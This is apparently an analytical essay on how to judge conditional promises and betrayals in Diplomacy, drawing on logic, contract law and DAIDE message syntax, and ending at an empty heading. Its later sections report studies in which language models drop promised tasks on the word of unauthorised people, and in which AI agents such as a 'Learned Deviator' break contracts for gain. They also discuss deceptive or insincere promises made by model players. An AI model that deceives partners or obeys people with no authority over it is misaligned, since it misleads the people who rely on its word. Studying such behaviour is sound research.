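Counting a promise as kept when its condition fails also makes unreliable players look honest. Suppose Austria promises Italy a move if Russia leaves Galicia. There is a 50% chance that Russia leaves, and Austria would then make the move only one time in five. The chance that Austria's promise counts as kept is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.6. If the chance of Russia leaving falls to 25%, that figure rises to 0.75 + (0.25 × 0.2) = 0.8. Austria is no more trustworthy, since it would still make the move only one time in five when Russia left. Edgington makes the same calculation about snow and an impassable road.

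### Lapse

"If" can work differently in a bet. Silva describes someone who says, "If this number is even, I bet it is six", before a draw that produces a five. The bet is off, so nobody wins or loses. The Italian probability theorist Bruno de Finetti built a logic on this idea in the 1930s. As Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2019) explain in *De Finettian Logics of Indicative Conditionals*, "if A, then B" is true when both parts are true, false when A is true and B is false, and void when A is false. On this view, Austria's promise lapses if the Russians stay.

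The American logician Nuel Belnap explored a similar proposal in 1970, though according to Silva he did not endorse it. Huitink defends it, holding that a conditional has a truth value only if its antecedent is true, in which case it has the same truth value as its consequent.

Some evidence suggests that people think this way. Égré and colleagues report a 2013 experiment in which participants judged conditional sentences "true", "false" or "neither". De Finetti's table fitted their answers better than its competitors did. The participants judged statements, not promises, so the experiment gives only indirect support for marking a promise as lapsed when its condition fails.

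It makes more sense to say that Austria made a promise that never fell due, and to keep it in the record, than to say that Austria promised nothing. Silva argues that a mother who tells her son to wear his coat if he goes out has given him an order, even if he stays at home. Edgington, who favours the comparison with bets, agrees that someone whose condition turns out false has still expressed something. Italy may also have planned its Spring moves around Austria's promise.

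De Finetti's logic handles promises with an "else" branch badly. Edgington's example is a mother who promises the beach if it doesn't rain and the cinema if it does. De Finetti counts an "and" sentence as true only if both parts are true. Since the weather always makes one part void, the mother's whole promise can never be true, though it can be false if she breaks the part that applies. Austria might make the same kind of promise to Turkey: "If Russia leaves Galicia, I will support you into Rumania, and if it stays, I will attack it there." The remedy is to record such a promise as two, one of which will fall due while the other lapses.

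Promises that depend on whether another promise is kept are harder to judge. Suppose England has told Germany that it will give up Denmark if Russia leaves Sweden. Italy then tells Germany, "If England keeps its word about Denmark, I will support you into Burgundy." Russia stays in Sweden, England stays in Denmark, and Italy gives no support. On trivial fulfilment, which counts a promise as kept when its condition fails, England has kept its word. Italy therefore owed Germany the support and broke its promise, even though England never gave up Denmark.

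De Finetti's table avoids this result because a conditional whose antecedent is void is itself void, so Italy's promise lapses too. But Égré and colleagues point out that the comparison with bets does not require this part of the table. A rival table by Cooper and Cantwell treats a void antecedent like a true one, which would mean Italy broke its promise. Since logic alone doesn't settle this, the annotator still has to decide whether Italy's condition was about Denmark or about England's honesty.

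Under another theory, Robert Stalnaker's, the researcher would ask what Austria would have done if the Russians had left. Edgington rejects this for promises. Someone who promises to see a doctor if the pain gets worse, and whose pain then gets better, hasn't broken the promise, even if they would have stayed at home had it got worse. A researcher may learn about Austria's honesty from what it would have done, but can't count that as something Austria did.

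### Was it a promise at all?

Promise Theory, which describes cooperation between independent agents such as computer programs, sets a stricter standard. Burgess (2026) writes in *Quantitative Promise Theory* that an offer that depends on a condition is "not yet a promise". It becomes complete only when an agent has also promised the condition. No agent can promise another agent's behaviour, so Austria can't complete such an offer by assuring Italy that Russia will leave.

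To complete Austria's promise, Russia would have to promise Austria that it will leave Galicia. Austria would have to accept that promise and then tell Italy that it was relying on Russia's word. Even these steps would guarantee nothing, because each power would only be stating its intentions.

An agent that promises both the condition and the act has in effect promised the act outright. Germany does this if it tells France, "I will leave Burgundy, and if I leave Burgundy I will support you into Belgium". France cannot do the same with the condition "if I take Munich", because it can promise to attack Munich but not that the attack will succeed.

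Most outside conditions in Diplomacy would fail this test, since the outsider has usually promised nothing. Suppose Russia leaves Galicia for its own reasons and Austria then keeps its army in Trieste. Under a literal reading of Burgess's definition, Austria would not have completed a promise to Italy, even though everything Austria asked for has happened. That seems too strict for a study of betrayal. The definition is more useful for judging how far Italy should have relied on Austria. An annotator can note whether Russia had promised to leave, because that promise would have given Italy better reason to expect Austria's move to Albania.

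### The life of a conditional promise

Munindar Singh and other researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several programs work together or bargain, describe a commitment by its state. They distinguish a lapsed commitment from a fulfilled one, as the comparison with bets suggests they should.

| State in multi-agent systems | Term for promises | In Austria's case |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Not yet due | Nobody knows whether the Russians will leave |
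| Detached | Due | Galicia is free of Russian units after Spring |
| Satisfied | Kept | Austria orders the move to Albania |
| Violated | Broken | The promise is due and Austria orders something else |
| Expired | Lapsed | A Russian unit is still in Galicia after Spring |
| Terminated | Withdrawn or released | Austria withdraws before the promise is due, or Italy releases Austria |

When a promiser changes its mind, the state of the promise helps determine whether there is a breach. If Austria tells Italy before the Spring orders that the offer is off, the promise ends without a breach, and Italy still has time to guard Venice. If Austria waits until the Russians have gone before announcing that it won't move, it has broken the promise despite giving notice.

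The scheme also covers an early move to Albania in Spring, which satisfies the commitment before its condition comes true.

The label "expired" doesn't show why the condition failed. Austria's promise expires whether Russia stays by its own choice or because Austria begged it to.

### When a party prevents the condition

Edgington also describes a head of department who agrees, at Fred's request, to arrange for him to give the Kant lectures if his appointment is extended, and who then does everything she can to stop the extension. If her promise counted as kept because its condition failed, she would get credit for doing what Fred asked. It is better to say that the promise lapsed, but that still seems to let her off too lightly.

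Contract law has rules for promisers who help cause a condition to fail. The UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts are model rules that contracting parties can adopt. Under Article 5.3.3, a party that prevents a condition from being met, contrary to good faith and fair dealing or to its duty to cooperate, may not rely on the failure. Section 245 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, is narrower. If a party's own breach by non-performance contributes materially to the failure of a condition on its duty, the law excuses the failure, and the party can owe performance even though the condition was not met.

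Neither rule applies just because a party caused the condition to fail. The party must also have broken an obligation to the other party. In the rulebook's sample game, Austria kept the Russian army in Galicia by blocking its move to Budapest. But Budapest is one of Austria's home centres, and Italy could hardly have expected Austria to let the Russians have it, so Austria's promise to Italy would lapse.

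If Austria had secretly asked Russia to stay in Galicia so that Austria could keep its own army in Trieste, a researcher could fairly treat the promise as due. Austria could still order the move in the fall, and would break its promise if it did not.

France's promise to support Italy into Tyrolia if France takes Munich is less straightforward. Suppose France secretly asks England to attack the Ruhr and cut the support for France's own attack on Munich. France has prevented the condition in bad faith, but even if the promise is treated as due, France can't support Italy into Tyrolia without Munich. A court could award Italy money instead, but a researcher can only record that France broke its promise by preventing the condition. Researchers should keep such cases separate from those in which a player could have given the promised order and didn't.

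If France told Italy that it would attack Munich with support from the Ruhr, and then didn't order the support, it broke that promise. If the support from the Ruhr would have been enough to take Munich, it is reasonable to hold France responsible for the support Italy lost as well. But if England would have cut the support from the Ruhr anyway, Italy lost nothing because France didn't order it. It is then fairest to record the promise about the attack as broken and the promise about Tyrolia as lapsed.

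If France never said it would attack, promising something "if I take Munich" does not commit it to trying. France may decide it needs its armies elsewhere. Italy could have asked for a promise to attack, but it didn't get one.

The promisee can interfere too. If Italy's army in Bohemia supports the German defence of Munich and so makes France's attack fail, Italy has no claim to French support. Such cases are usually easy to judge because the promisee is responsible for the failure.

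Article 5.3.3 also covers a party that makes a condition come true in bad faith. Suppose Turkey tells Austria, "If Russia attacks you this spring, I will attack Sevastopol in the fall." Austria then secretly arranges for Russia to attack Budapest, expecting the attack to bounce. The condition is literally met, but Turkey could refuse to move without breaking its word. An annotator who read only the orders would wrongly label the refusal a broken promise, because the evidence of the arrangement would be in the messages between Austria and Russia.

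### When "if" means "only if"

A lapsed promise leaves the promiser free to act or not, but sometimes acting hurts the promisee. Suppose Austria tells Italy, "If France enters Piedmont this spring, I will move an army into Tyrolia in the fall." Italy takes this to mean that Austria will otherwise stay out of Tyrolia, which borders Venice, and moves its army out of Venice. France never enters Piedmont, but Austria moves into Tyrolia anyway.

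Read literally, Austria's words don't cover what it will do if France stays away, but Italy's reading is natural. Edgington's older entry describes someone who knows that a match is off because all the players have flu. Asked whether it will go ahead, this person answers, "If it rains, the match will be cancelled." The answer is true but misleading, because the listener assumes that the weather makes a difference.

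A researcher can begin by asking whether the promisee wants the act. Italy wants the Austrian army to go to Albania, so it is unlikely to complain if Austria goes there while the Russians are still in Galicia. But Italy doesn't want an Austrian army in Tyrolia and would accept one only as a defence against France. "Only if" is therefore the more plausible reading of the Tyrolia promise, and the annotator can fill in the "else" branch with "Austria stays out of Tyrolia". If the condition fails and Austria enters Tyrolia anyway, it breaks this second promise, even though the first one has lapsed.

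Support is usually welcome, but it can harm a player who has arranged a bounce to keep a province empty, as Russian support into Budapest harmed Austria in the rulebook's example.

The annotator should still look for confirmation in the messages, such as an earlier request from Italy to keep Tyrolia empty. Without it, it is safer to record that Austria may have misled Italy. Reading "only if" into every conditional promise would double the number of promises and create breaches that no player had thought of.

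### Conditions that the promiser knows will fail

Suppose Russia has told Austria privately that its army will stay in Galicia all year, and Austria believes it. Austria then offers Italy the move to Albania "if Russia leaves Galicia". Italy, hoping for a safer border, agrees not to build another army. Russia stays, as Austria expected, so the promise lapses.

Austria hasn't broken the promise, but it has deceived Italy. Edgington remarks in the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that people who say "if" are nearly always ignorant of something relevant, or they would have no reason to say it. Italy therefore assumes that Austria doesn't know what Russia will do. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry includes a similar case from David Lewis. Someone says of some edible mushrooms, "You won't eat those and live." The listener leaves them alone, so the sentence is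 true. The speaker hasn't lied but has misled the listener.

The annotator should mark this as a deceptive promise that lapsed. That label requires evidence from before the promise, such as Russia's message to Austria. An unlikely condition is not enough evidence, because players regularly make honest promises about unlikely events, which are often the ones they most want to be ready for.

A promiser can also be insincere about what it will do if the condition is met. A language model playing Austria might write in its private plan that it will keep the army in Trieste even if the Russians leave. If they do leave, researchers can see whether it carries out that plan. If they stay, the promise lapses. Counting it as broken would blame Austria for something it never did, while counting it as kept would credit Austria for Russia's decision. Neither the orders nor the outcome can reveal the insincerity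 in that case, so researchers who want to measure it have to use the private plans and report it separately from betrayal.

### Late and partial conditions

Austria's promise depends on the position after the Spring moves. If the Russian army leaves in the Fall instead, the promise has already lapsed. Italy might feel that Austria should now move in Spring 1903, but Austria may have set the date to keep its army free during 1903.

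The players can extend the promise themselves. If Austria writes during the Fall negotiation, "I am still waiting for Russia to go", Italy has reason to think the offer is still open, and the annotator should record a new promise with a new date. A promise that never had a date, like many that begin with "once", can still come due if the event happens late. The longer the delay, the more the annotator should look for signs that both players had forgotten the promise.

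Conditions can also come true in part. Suppose Austria says, "If Russia leaves Galicia and Rumania, I will move my army out of Trieste", and Russia leaves only Galicia. Under de Finetti's rule for "and", one false half makes the whole condition false, so the promise lapses. That result also makes sense for Austria, which would still have a Russian neighbour in Rumania.

In a contract, someone who receives half of what was agreed might pay half the price. Promises in Diplomacy can rarely be reduced this way, because an army cannot give half a support or move halfway to Albania. If a promise does divide naturally, such as a promise to withdraw one army for each Russian army that leaves, it is really several promises, and the annotator can judge each one.

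### A wrong forecast

A player who promises to act in the same phase as the condition must predict whether the condition will be met, and may be wrong. Suppose Austria promises to support Turkey into Rumania in spring if Russia leaves Galicia that same season. Austria expects Russia to stay and withholds the support, but Russia leaves.

The most sensible reading is that Austria promised to support Turkey if Austria had good reason to expect the Russians to leave, since it could not have promised to guess correctly. If the promise is judged by the result instead, it was due and Austria didn't keep it. Turkey could add that Austria chose those words and could have avoided the risk by promising support for the fall.

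Under this reading, an honest mistake excuses the promiser. If Russia had told Austria that it would stay, Austria acted reasonably. If Russia had announced that it was leaving and Austria had no reason to doubt it, the excuse fails and Austria broke its promise. If the messages and plans show neither, the annotator should write "due, not performed, excuse unknown", because the missing evidence could support either conclusion.

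Turkey may judge differently, since it has only its own messages and the results. In Burgess's theory, the promiser, the promisee and any third party able to observe can each judge from their own information whether an agent kept a promise. A researcher with access to everyone's plans may therefore excuse Austria while Turkey still believes that Austria betrayed it. If the study is about how players react to betrayal, Turkey's judgement is the one that matters.

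The opposite mistake is less serious. If Austria supports Turkey and Russia stays, Austria has given support that it didn't owe.

### An attack after the promise has lapsed

Finally, suppose the Russians stay in Galicia, the Albanian promise lapses, and Austria uses its army in Trieste to attack Venice in the fall. The attack doesn't revive the promise, though Italy will certainly call it a betrayal. Austria said only when the army would go to Albania and gave no assurance about what the army would do otherwise.

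The annotator should therefore look for another promise that the attack did break, perhaps an alliance or an agreement to leave Venice alone. If there is one, the attack counts once, as a breach of that promise. Otherwise, it is an ordinary hostile move. Silva's nurse example illustrates how an act can be seriously wrong without disobeying the instruction under discussion.

The attack may still be evidence about whether the earlier promise was sincere. If Austria's Spring plan already included a Fall attack on Venice, Austria probably talked about Albania to keep Italy's army away, and the annotator should mark the promise as insincere.

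### Verdicts

In the table below, a promise lapses if its condition fails, unless the promiser unfairly prevented the condition from being met, either in bad faith or by breaking its word to the promisee. An asterisk marks the cells where trivial fulfilment, lapse and the legal rules on prevention give different verdicts; trivial fulfilment would give "kept" in all of them. The table omits Burgess's stricter definition because it would change most of the verdicts to "no complete promise".

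| What happened to the antecedent | The promiser gave the promised order | The promiser did not give it |
|---|---|---|
| It came true | Kept | Broken, unless the promiser has an accepted excuse, such as an honest wrong forecast |
| It failed through outsiders | Lapsed; the order was voluntary, but may break an "only if" promise * | Lapsed * |
| It failed through the promiser | Kept if the promiser prevented the condition unfairly; otherwise lapsed * | Broken if the promiser prevented the condition unfairly; otherwise lapsed * |
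| It failed through the promisee | Lapsed; the order was voluntary * | Lapsed * |
| Nobody can tell | Not broken, but either kept or lapsed * | No verdict, because the promise may have been due |

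## When the promised act is given but outsiders defeat it

Suppose France does take Munich in Spring 1902, so it must now keep its promise to support Italy into Tyrolia in the fall. France orders its army in Munich to support an Italian army from Piedmont into Tyrolia, where Austria has an army. A Russian army in Berlin attacks Munich. The attack fails, but it cuts the French support, so Italy's army attacks with a strength of 1 against Austria's 1 and bounces.

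France promised support and ordered it, so it kept its promise. If France had instead written "I will get you into Tyrolia", Italy could say the promise was broken, because the Italian army is still in Piedmont.

### Effort and result

UNIDROIT's *Chapter 5*, part of the same model contract rules as the article on prevented conditions, separates a duty to achieve a specific result from a duty of best efforts. A distributor who promises 15,000 sales in a year and makes 13,000 has failed to perform. One who promises "best efforts" to expand sales must do what a reasonable firm of the same kind would do, such as advertise and visit customers, but does not have to reach a particular number.

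French law calls these obligations of result and obligations of *moyens*, or means. The first carry strict liability, while a breach of the second depends on fault. DiMatteo, Infantino and colleagues (2025) explain in *Role of Effort in Contract Performance* that, on the usual view of English and American law, the reasons for a failure don't matter, but they argue that effort counts there too. In one of their examples, an agent is hired to obtain contracts from other people and gets none. Whether that is a breach depends partly on how hard the agent tried. A Diplomacy player who promises to get Russia out of Galicia is in much the same position.

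"I will support you" promises a specific result, but a modest one: France has to write the order, and no outsider can stop it. "I will get you into Tyrolia" is harder to classify. UNIDROIT lists four factors to consider:

- **The wording.** A builder who says that work "will be completed before 31 December" guarantees the date, while one who will "try to complete" it does not. "You will be in Tyrolia by winter" sounds like a guarantee and "I'll help you get in" does not.
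- **The price and other terms.** An unusually high price suggests a guarantee. If Italy gave France a supply centre in return for Tyrolia, it probably expected more than an attempt.
- **The risk.** A space agency whose past launches failed 22% of the time does not guarantee that a satellite will reach orbit, even if it undertakes to put it there. A seller who promises 20 tons of steel on a certain day does guarantee delivery, because this is normally easy.
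- **The other party's influence.** A firm that trains a customer's engineers cannot promise that they will master a new process, since this depends partly on the engineers. Italy also has to order its own army into Tyrolia, and could add support from an army in Venice.

"I will get you into Tyrolia" sounds like a guarantee, but the risk and Italy's influence are reasons not to read it as one. It seems best to read the message as a promise of effort unless Italy gave something in return for certainty or France dismissed the danger, for example by writing "Russia won't touch Munich, I guarantee it".

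A promise of effort still requires France to order the support, the obvious way to help. It may also require France to ask Russia not to attack Munich, or to suggest that Italy add support from Venice. With that second support, Italy would have entered Tyrolia, 2 against 1, despite the Russian attack. More is expected of an expert under the UNIDROIT rules, so an annotator can reasonably expect more of an experienced player than of a beginner.

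If the meaning is still unclear, lawyers can apply Article 4.6 of the Principles, printed with official comments in Unilex's *Preamble (Purpose of the Principles)*, which interprets the terms against the party that supplied them. Italy would get the benefit of the doubt if France wrote the promise, but France would get it if Italy proposed the wording and France only replied "agreed". I would not use this rule to count betrayals, because it determines who should bear the consequences of unclear wording, not what the players meant. An annotator can record both readings instead.

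If France guaranteed the result, it did not keep its promise, even though it gave the order. The annotator should record the order and the missed result separately, because a player who tried and failed behaved differently from one who never tried.

Italy cannot complain about a failure it caused. In an example from UNIDROIT's *Chapter 7*, a landowner who locks the gate cannot object that the builder has not started work. If Italy sends its army from Piedmont to Marseilles instead, the French support is void, but France has still kept its promise.

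### An order that France never gives

Now suppose France also has an army in Kiel, and Russia has a fleet in the Baltic Sea as well as its army in Berlin. Together the two Russian units could take Kiel, 2 against 1. France uses its army in Munich to support Kiel instead of Italy. Russia attacks Kiel and bounces, 2 against 2, and Italy bounces in Tyrolia.

This time France did not give the order, so there is no effort to weigh against the result, and France needs an excuse.

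The case for one is that circumstances changed. When France made the promise, the Russian army was still in Prussia and France would have given up little by providing the support. By the fall, providing it might have meant losing a supply centre. UNIDROIT's *Chapter 6* recognises "hardship" when events fundamentally change the balance of a contract, for example by greatly increasing the cost of performance. The events must become known after the agreement and be beyond the disadvantaged party's control. That party must also have been unable to take them into account and must not have accepted the risk.

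A second possible excuse is *force majeure*, an obstacle beyond a party's control that it could not reasonably have foreseen, avoided or overcome. This excuse fits France less well, because nothing prevented it from ordering its army to support Italy. It would fit better if France had promised support for Spring 1903 and Russia had driven the French army out of Munich the previous fall.

The strongest argument against both excuses is that France could have seen the danger coming. The Russian army in Prussia was one move from Berlin, and the fleet was already in the Baltic. UNIDROIT gives the example of a supplier who agrees to sell oil at a fixed price for five years despite serious political tension in the region. A war then drives up the price, but the supplier cannot claim hardship because the rise was foreseeable.

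France could also have protected Kiel and kept the promise. Its army in neighboring Ruhr could have supported Kiel, leaving the army in Munich free to help Italy.

Finally, France said nothing about the Russian units, though it saw them before the Fall negotiation and could have raised them then. A party that claims hardship must ask to renegotiate without undue delay, and asking does not in itself entitle it to stop performing. On these facts, France broke its promise.

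Applied strictly, though, the legal test would excuse almost nobody in Diplomacy, because an attack by any neighbour is foreseeable in some sense. The annotator should ask what the promiser had reason to expect on that board at that time. France would have a much better excuse if the threat to Kiel had come from England, after months of reliable alliance, and only the army in Munich could have met it. A language model used as a judge might label both cases "under pressure", but pressure alone doesn't show that the promiser had no reasonable alternative.

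The kind of threat matters too. If Russia had threatened Munich itself, France would have had no reason to order its army there to hold instead of supporting Italy, because a supporting unit defends its province as well as a holding one does.

### What a warning changes

Suppose France writes to Italy during the Fall negotiation, "I need Munich to defend Kiel. Don't count on me for Tyrolia." Italy can then add support from Venice, keep its army at home or try to persuade France to defend Kiel with the army in the Ruhr instead.

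France's warning does not cancel its promise. Under Article 1.3 of the Principles, a party can end a binding contract only according to its terms, by agreement or as the other articles allow. If France has no good excuse, it still breaks its promise, but it does so openly, so Italy does not order an attack that depends on French help. A study of deception should separate this from cases where France stays silent.

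Silence can be a fault even when the failure itself is excusable. Under UNIDROIT's rule on *force majeure*, a party that cannot perform must tell the other party about the obstacle within a reasonable time. Otherwise it is liable for the harm that the lack of notice causes. An annotator can ask whether France had an excuse for withholding the support and, separately, whether it told Italy in time.

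"In time" means before Italy's last chance to change its orders. In DAIDE, a player can replace a movement order until the deadline, but a game can stop all negotiation some seconds earlier. If Russia's plans lead France to change its orders in that gap, the server will reject any warning it sends Italy. France then has an excuse for not warning Italy, though not necessarily for withholding the support.

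DAIDE also has separate messages for announcing a change and asking for permission. The token FCT, for "fact", can override an earlier agreement without the other power's consent:

`FCT (NOT (XDO ((FRA AMY MUN) SUP (ITA AMY PIE) MTO TYR)))`

This tells Italy that France will not give the support. If France instead sends `PRP (NAR (XDO (...)))`, with the same order inside, it is proposing to end their agreement about that order. The annotator should treat FCT as a warning and an accepted NAR as a release.

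France might also offer to support Italy the following spring. UNIDROIT allows a party to correct a failure promptly when appropriate, but the other party can still claim for harm caused by the delay. This offer is therefore a reason to record a new promise while keeping the fall breach on record.

### Who can release France

If Italy writes, "Forget Tyrolia, look after Kiel", France no longer owes the support. Under UNIDROIT's rules, a release requires both sides to agree, but an offer to release someone for nothing in return counts as accepted unless they promptly reject it, so France doesn't have to reply.

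A release that asks for something in return is different, because the other side has to agree to it. In one of the organisation's examples, a bank offers to give up half of a debt if the borrower pays more interest on the rest, and the release takes effect only if the borrower accepts. Likewise, if Italy offers to give up the support France promised for Tyrolia in return for Marseilles, France still owes that support until it accepts the offer.

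An outsider such as Russia cannot release France from its promise to Italy, however powerful Russia is. If Russia says, "Italy has changed its mind about Tyrolia", that is only a claim about what Italy wants, and France should check with Italy. Messages forwarded through DAIDE carry the same risk, since the specification does not guarantee that they are genuine.

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* tests how well language models handle attempts to cancel a promised task in a workplace chat. At an employee's request, a shared assistant promises to do something once a condition holds. Later, someone tries to cancel the request: the employee, a colleague the employee named to decide, another colleague, a manager or a bot. Some cancel directly, while others hint, report that the employee has cancelled or claim that the task is impossible. In one version, the employee cancels and a colleague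 then tells the assistant to go ahead.

The researchers combined 15 such situations with eight tasks and varied the wording, the length of the wait and whether a written policy stated who could cancel. This gave 1,440 episodes. They used 360 to adjust their prompts and judge, and reported results from six models on the other 1,080.

Without a policy, one of the smaller models, Qwen3.5-9B, carried out the task in 69% of runs after the employee had directly cancelled it. The larger Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol never did this, but they often obeyed the wrong person. They dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs, respectively, when a colleague directly cancelled it, and in 97% and 100% when a manager did. Forgetting may explain some of these cases, because Qwen3.8-27B also dropped 31% of promises that nobody had cancelled.

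The written policy made both larger models less likely to drop a promise, without asking the employee, on the word of someone with no right to cancel it. The rate fell from 64% to 21% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 28% to 1% for gpt-6.1-sol, counting hints and messages from bots as well as direct cancellations.

Second-hand reports are the closest match to Russia's message about Tyrolia. Without a policy, four of the six models checked such a report with the employee in at most 10% of runs. The five models given a list of promises to keep still needed the policy. Without it, they recorded a promise as released in 42% to 85% of runs when someone with no right to cancel it said it was cancelled.

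A model playing France might therefore believe Russia too easily. But the assistant in the study gained nothing by dropping a promise. In Diplomacy, a model might be more suspicious of a rival, or might welcome the rival's message as a pretext for breaking its promise. Either way, France is still bound by its promise to Italy. If France could have asked Italy before the deadline and didn't, believing it had been released is a weak excuse.

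### A support for the wrong move

Suppose Italy has armies in Piedmont and Venice and has told France that the one in Piedmont will move to Tyrolia. France orders support for a move from Venice instead. The army in Venice holds, so the support does nothing, and France later says it made a mistake.

A DAIDE server would accept this order with the reply MBV ("might be valid") because an army in Venice could move to Tyrolia. After the moves, it would give the result NSO, so the annotator has to check the messages to see whether France supported the wrong army or Italy changed its plan without telling France.

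UNIDROIT's definition of non-performance includes defective performance, so Italy did not get what France promised. But France may not have betrayed Italy, because a player who names the wrong province by accident has not decided to break their word.

The record can provide some evidence. If France wrote "support Piedmont to Tyrolia" in its private plan for the phase, or had the correct order in an earlier draft, a slip is likely. A slip is also more plausible if the players had discussed both Italian moves, or if France made similar mistakes that hurt itself. If France wrote in the plan that Italy must not get into Tyrolia, the claim is probably false.

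The board alone rarely shows whether a claimed slip was real. France loses little by faking one, because its army in Munich defends itself equally well whichever Italian move it supports. An apology after the results is weak evidence for the same reason. The annotator should accept the excuse when evidence from before the moves supports it, and otherwise write "due, not performed, slip claimed".

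### A cut arranged in secret

A promiser can also give the correct order and make sure it fails. Suppose France wants to appear loyal to Italy without angering Austria, so it secretly asks Russia to attack Munich from Berlin. France orders its unit in Munich to give the promised support, Russia's attack cuts that support, and France blames Russia.

Only messages, private plans or other evidence of an arrangement can distinguish an honest failure from one the promiser arranged, as when France asked England to attack the Ruhr.

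In DAIDE, France's request to Russia could be as short as `PRP (XDO ((RUS AMY BER) MTO MUN))`. If the log contains this proposal and Russia's YES, France broke its promise. Italy was relying on a real attempt to help, and France cannot claim that an obstacle it arranged was beyond its control.

The annotator should distinguish between France asking for the attack and only knowing about it. If Russia told France about the attack and France did not warn Italy, France's silence may breach a promise to do its best, but France did not arrange the cut. If France neither asked for the attack nor knew about it, France did what it promised.

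Board evidence can do little more than raise suspicion. An unsupported Russian attack on Munich could hardly have dislodged the French army, so Russia probably wanted to cut the support that army was giving or keep it in place. Russia might have done this for its own reasons or as a favour to Austria. If researchers have only the orders, or if the players could talk outside the recorded channel, the researchers should record that France gave the order and that they cannot rule out an arrangement.

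### Asking for an explanation in DAIDE

DAIDE lets a program accuse another of going back on its word. At level 80 of the language, it can send EXP, for "explain", with a turn and an earlier message from the accused power. If France had proposed the support, Italy could write:

`EXP (FAL 1902) (PRP (XDO ((FRA AMY MUN) SUP (ITA AMY PIE) MTO TYR)))`

This asks France to explain its Fall moves in light of that proposal. Diplomacy AI Development Environment gives these meanings for the main replies:

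| Reply to EXP | Meaning | When France might use it |
|---|---|---|
| YES | "Yes I know", with no explanation | It openly broke the promise |
| REJ | It didn't send the message | It denies making the promise |
| IDK | There is nothing to explain, because "they don't conflict" | It gave the support and Russia cut it |
| SRY | "I'm sorry" | It supported the wrong move, or regrets breaking the promise |

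France can also reply BWX, meaning the matter is none of Italy's business. According to the specification, Italy will often respond to a YES or BWX by declaring the peace between them over.

A researcher can check REJ against the message log and IDK against the orders. But IDK would be just as accurate about the order if France had arranged the cut, and France could send SRY after either a mistake or a betrayal. France also chooses its reply after seeing the results, when it has a strong incentive to pick the one that makes it look best.

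None of the replies means "I had to defend Kiel". If France instead warns Italy with FCT, Italy can ask WHY at level 130, and France can answer POB, meaning that the board position or the previous moves explain it. Italy can then look at the Russian units near Kiel and decide whether to release France before either has to submit final orders.

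## Computing a betrayal rate when some promises are conditional

A betrayal rate is the number of promises a player broke divided by the number the player could have broken. Conditional promises can distort both numbers. If Austria promises to move its army out of Trieste provided that Russia leaves Galicia, and Russia stays, Austria can keep its army in Trieste without breaking the promise. A researcher who overlooks the condition would wrongly add one to both numbers.

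### Missing orders in the Cicero study

In 2024, Wongkamjan and colleagues published the results of 24 games between humans and Cicero. Each game had two to four human players, and Cicero played the other powers. Games typically ended after 14 movement turns of ten minutes each. The players sent 27,665 messages across the 24 games.

To compare these messages with moves, the researchers trained a parser to translate English into abstract meaning representation, a notation for who does what in a sentence. They then took the announced moves from the parser's output and applied this definition of a broken commitment:

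BC(*a*, *A*) = 1 if *a* ∉ *A*, and 0 otherwise

Here *a* is an action that a player announced or agreed to, and *A* is the set of that player's final orders. A result of 1 means the player broke the commitment.

The formula has no term for a promise's condition. When Austria promises to move to Albania if Russia leaves Galicia, *a* is the move to Albania, and the result is 1 whenever that move is missing, whether or not Russia has left Galicia. The researchers' notation had a label for conditions, but their formula doesn't use it.

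To test the detector, they compared its output with experts' judgements of 4,792 messages.

| | Detector reported a broken commitment | Detector reported nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Experts saw a lie | 20 | 8 |
| Experts saw no lie | 19 | 4,745 |

Precision is the share of the detector's alarms that were right, here 20/39, or 0.51. Recall is the share of the experts' lies that the detector found, here 20/28, or 0.71. Because there were only 39 alarms, the precision is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.36 to 0.66.

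In one false alarm, Turkey told Italy, "If you retreat from Serbia into Budapest, then I'm in", and Italy answered, "I will do that if Serbia gets dislodged." Italy was apparently promising to retreat to Budapest if an attack drove its unit out of Serbia. The parser dropped the condition and turned the reply into "I will move to Serbia". Italy gave no such order, so the detector reported a broken commitment.

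A better parser alone would not have fixed this, because the retreat to Budapest would not appear among Italy's movement orders. Players order retreats only after the moves, and Italy could have ordered one only if its unit had been dislodged.

Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute the low precision to parsing errors and to a definition that covers only moves. They don't say how many of the 19 false alarms involved conditions.

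Their published rates use all messages as the denominator.

| Sender and receiver | Reported broken commitments | Messages | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 35 | 2,276 | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 63 | 5,151 | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 53 | 6,960 | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 77 | 13,319 | 0.6% |

Many messages contain no promise, so these figures do not mean that humans kept more than 98% of their promises. In the human games used to train the parser, annotators found no intended move in about half of the 8,878 passages they labelled.

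Dividing by messages also favours a talkative player. Cicero sent about 205 messages for each power it played, and humans sent about 107. The detector reported nearly the same number of broken commitments per player, 1.3 for Cicero and 1.4 for humans. Even that comparison assumes that false alarms were equally common for both. If humans attached more conditions to their promises, the detector would have exaggerated their breaches more than Cicero's.

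The players' own labels can't replace the detector. Experts found 16 lies in a sample of 1,611 messages from humans, but the senders had marked only three of the 16 as lies. In one example, Germany asked France to keep Burgundy clear. France agreed, marked its answer as truthful and then moved into Burgundy. France may have meant it and changed its mind later.

### Contracts between DeepMind's agents

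In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles et al., 2022), the full paper behind Bachrach and Kramár's article, agents agree on formal contracts, so there is no English to interpret. A contract lists the actions each agent may take on the next turn, and an agent breaks it by choosing any other action.

Under a "peace" contract, for example, an agent may not try to move into a province that the other agent occupies. Trying is a breach even if the move bounces. Whether an agent kept its contract therefore depends only on what it chose to do, and these contracts cannot include an outside condition.

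Several kinds of agent in the study can break their contracts. A "Simple Deviator" ignores a contract when it chooses its moves. A "Conditional Deviator" assumes that its partner will keep the contract and looks for the most profitable response. Its name does not refer to conditional promises. A "Learned Deviator" keeps its contracts until breaking one would bring a large enough gain and the other agents are too weak to retaliate effectively.

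The Learned Deviator agent kept more than 99.7% of its agreements. Unlike the Cicero rates, this percentage uses the number of agreements as the denominator.

After a single breach, the study's Sanctioning Agents try to lower the offender's chance of winning for the rest of the game. This works with contracts that leave no doubt about what counts as a breach. If such an agent instead applied the Cicero study's formula to Austria's promise, it could wrongly record a breach and punish Austria for the rest of the game because Russia had stayed in Galicia.

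### Language models as judges

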